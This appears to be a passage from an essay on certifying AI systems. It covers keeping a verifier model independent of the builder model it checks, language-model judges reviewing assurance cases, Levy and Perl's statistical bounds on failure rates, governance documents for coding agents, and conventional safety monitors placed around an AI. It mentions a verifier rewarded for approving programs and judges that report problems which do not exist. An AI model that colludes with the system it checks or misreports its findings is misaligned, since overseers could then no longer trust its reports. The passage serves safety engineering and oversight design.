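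Sion and April propose that companies separate the builder and verifier in three ways. The verifier should not see the builder's reasoning, the builder should not control when the verifier runs or stops, and nobody should reward the verifier for approving the program. An auditor could check the first two from access settings and logs. The third is harder to check because it may depend on how another company trained the model.

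In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave four models written review criteria and asked them to assess assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real weaknesses, but they also reported problems that didn't exist and made comments too general to help the developers. All four models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. A certification authority would still need evidence about the specific model it planned to use.

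### Certifying general AI systems on the aviation model

Levy and Perl propose extending aviation's approach to AI in general, with the 10⁻⁹ target as their precedent. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and define the inputs to which it applies. Statistical tests would then be used to estimate an upper limit on the system's failure rate. Separating these stages is sensible because how much risk to accept is a political question, which engineers should not have to settle while choosing their tests.

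For the second stage, Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA. It takes one input, such as an image of a road, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's confidence score for the most likely wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and estimates how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a set threshold. The tester needs no access to the model's internals. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

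An extension of the method averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error. At 99% confidence, the number of inputs needed is:

n = ln(2 / 0.01) / (2 × margin²)

A margin of one percentage point requires about 26,500 inputs, which is feasible, but a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁸, which would take some 84,000 years at a million inputs a second. The method could therefore support a modest claim about an image classifier, but not the aviation figure that inspired it. It does not cover deliberate attacks, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal distribution does not always fit, for example when a language model's input contains typing errors.

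For language models, defining a failure is a deeper problem than the number of tests. Engineers can define a failure for a braking system, such as not stopping for a pedestrian. A general assistant may have to explain a contract, write a program or advise someone who is ill, and nobody can list the right response to every request. The authority could set a limit of one failure in a million, but the testers would have no complete definition of what to count as a failure. Testing small changes to known inputs would also miss kinds of requests that nobody anticipated.

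Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, accepts that DO-178C's requirements break down for AI systems as a whole, but proposes applying them to the documents that govern those systems. These include a company's standing instructions to a model and the project files that tell coding agents how to behave. Each document should link its rules to evidence, define what evidence is sufficient, and state when the rules need review. For example, if an agent must not change a customer database, the document would name the log that shows whether the agent has changed it, and would require a new check whenever the company changed the model.

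An auditor could check such a document, and many companies would probably benefit from writing one. Zietsman reports that 37% of the AI governance documents in an earlier study fell below a quality threshold, but the proposal also promotes Zietsman's own framework for judging them. A complete set of instructions is not evidence that the model will follow them. DO-178C also calls for good requirements, but most of its objectives concern showing that the finished program satisfies them.

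A company can avoid some of the problem by certifying a simpler system around the AI. TR 5469 describes supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits, much like the safety monitors that Rushby favours for aircraft. A general AI agent could run the chemical plant while conventional SIL 3 software closed the feed valve whenever the pressure passed its limit. Engineers could specify, test and assess that software in the usual way. This works where the danger can be expressed as a limit on something a sensor can measure, but no comparable sensor exists for bad medical advice or a misleading safety report.
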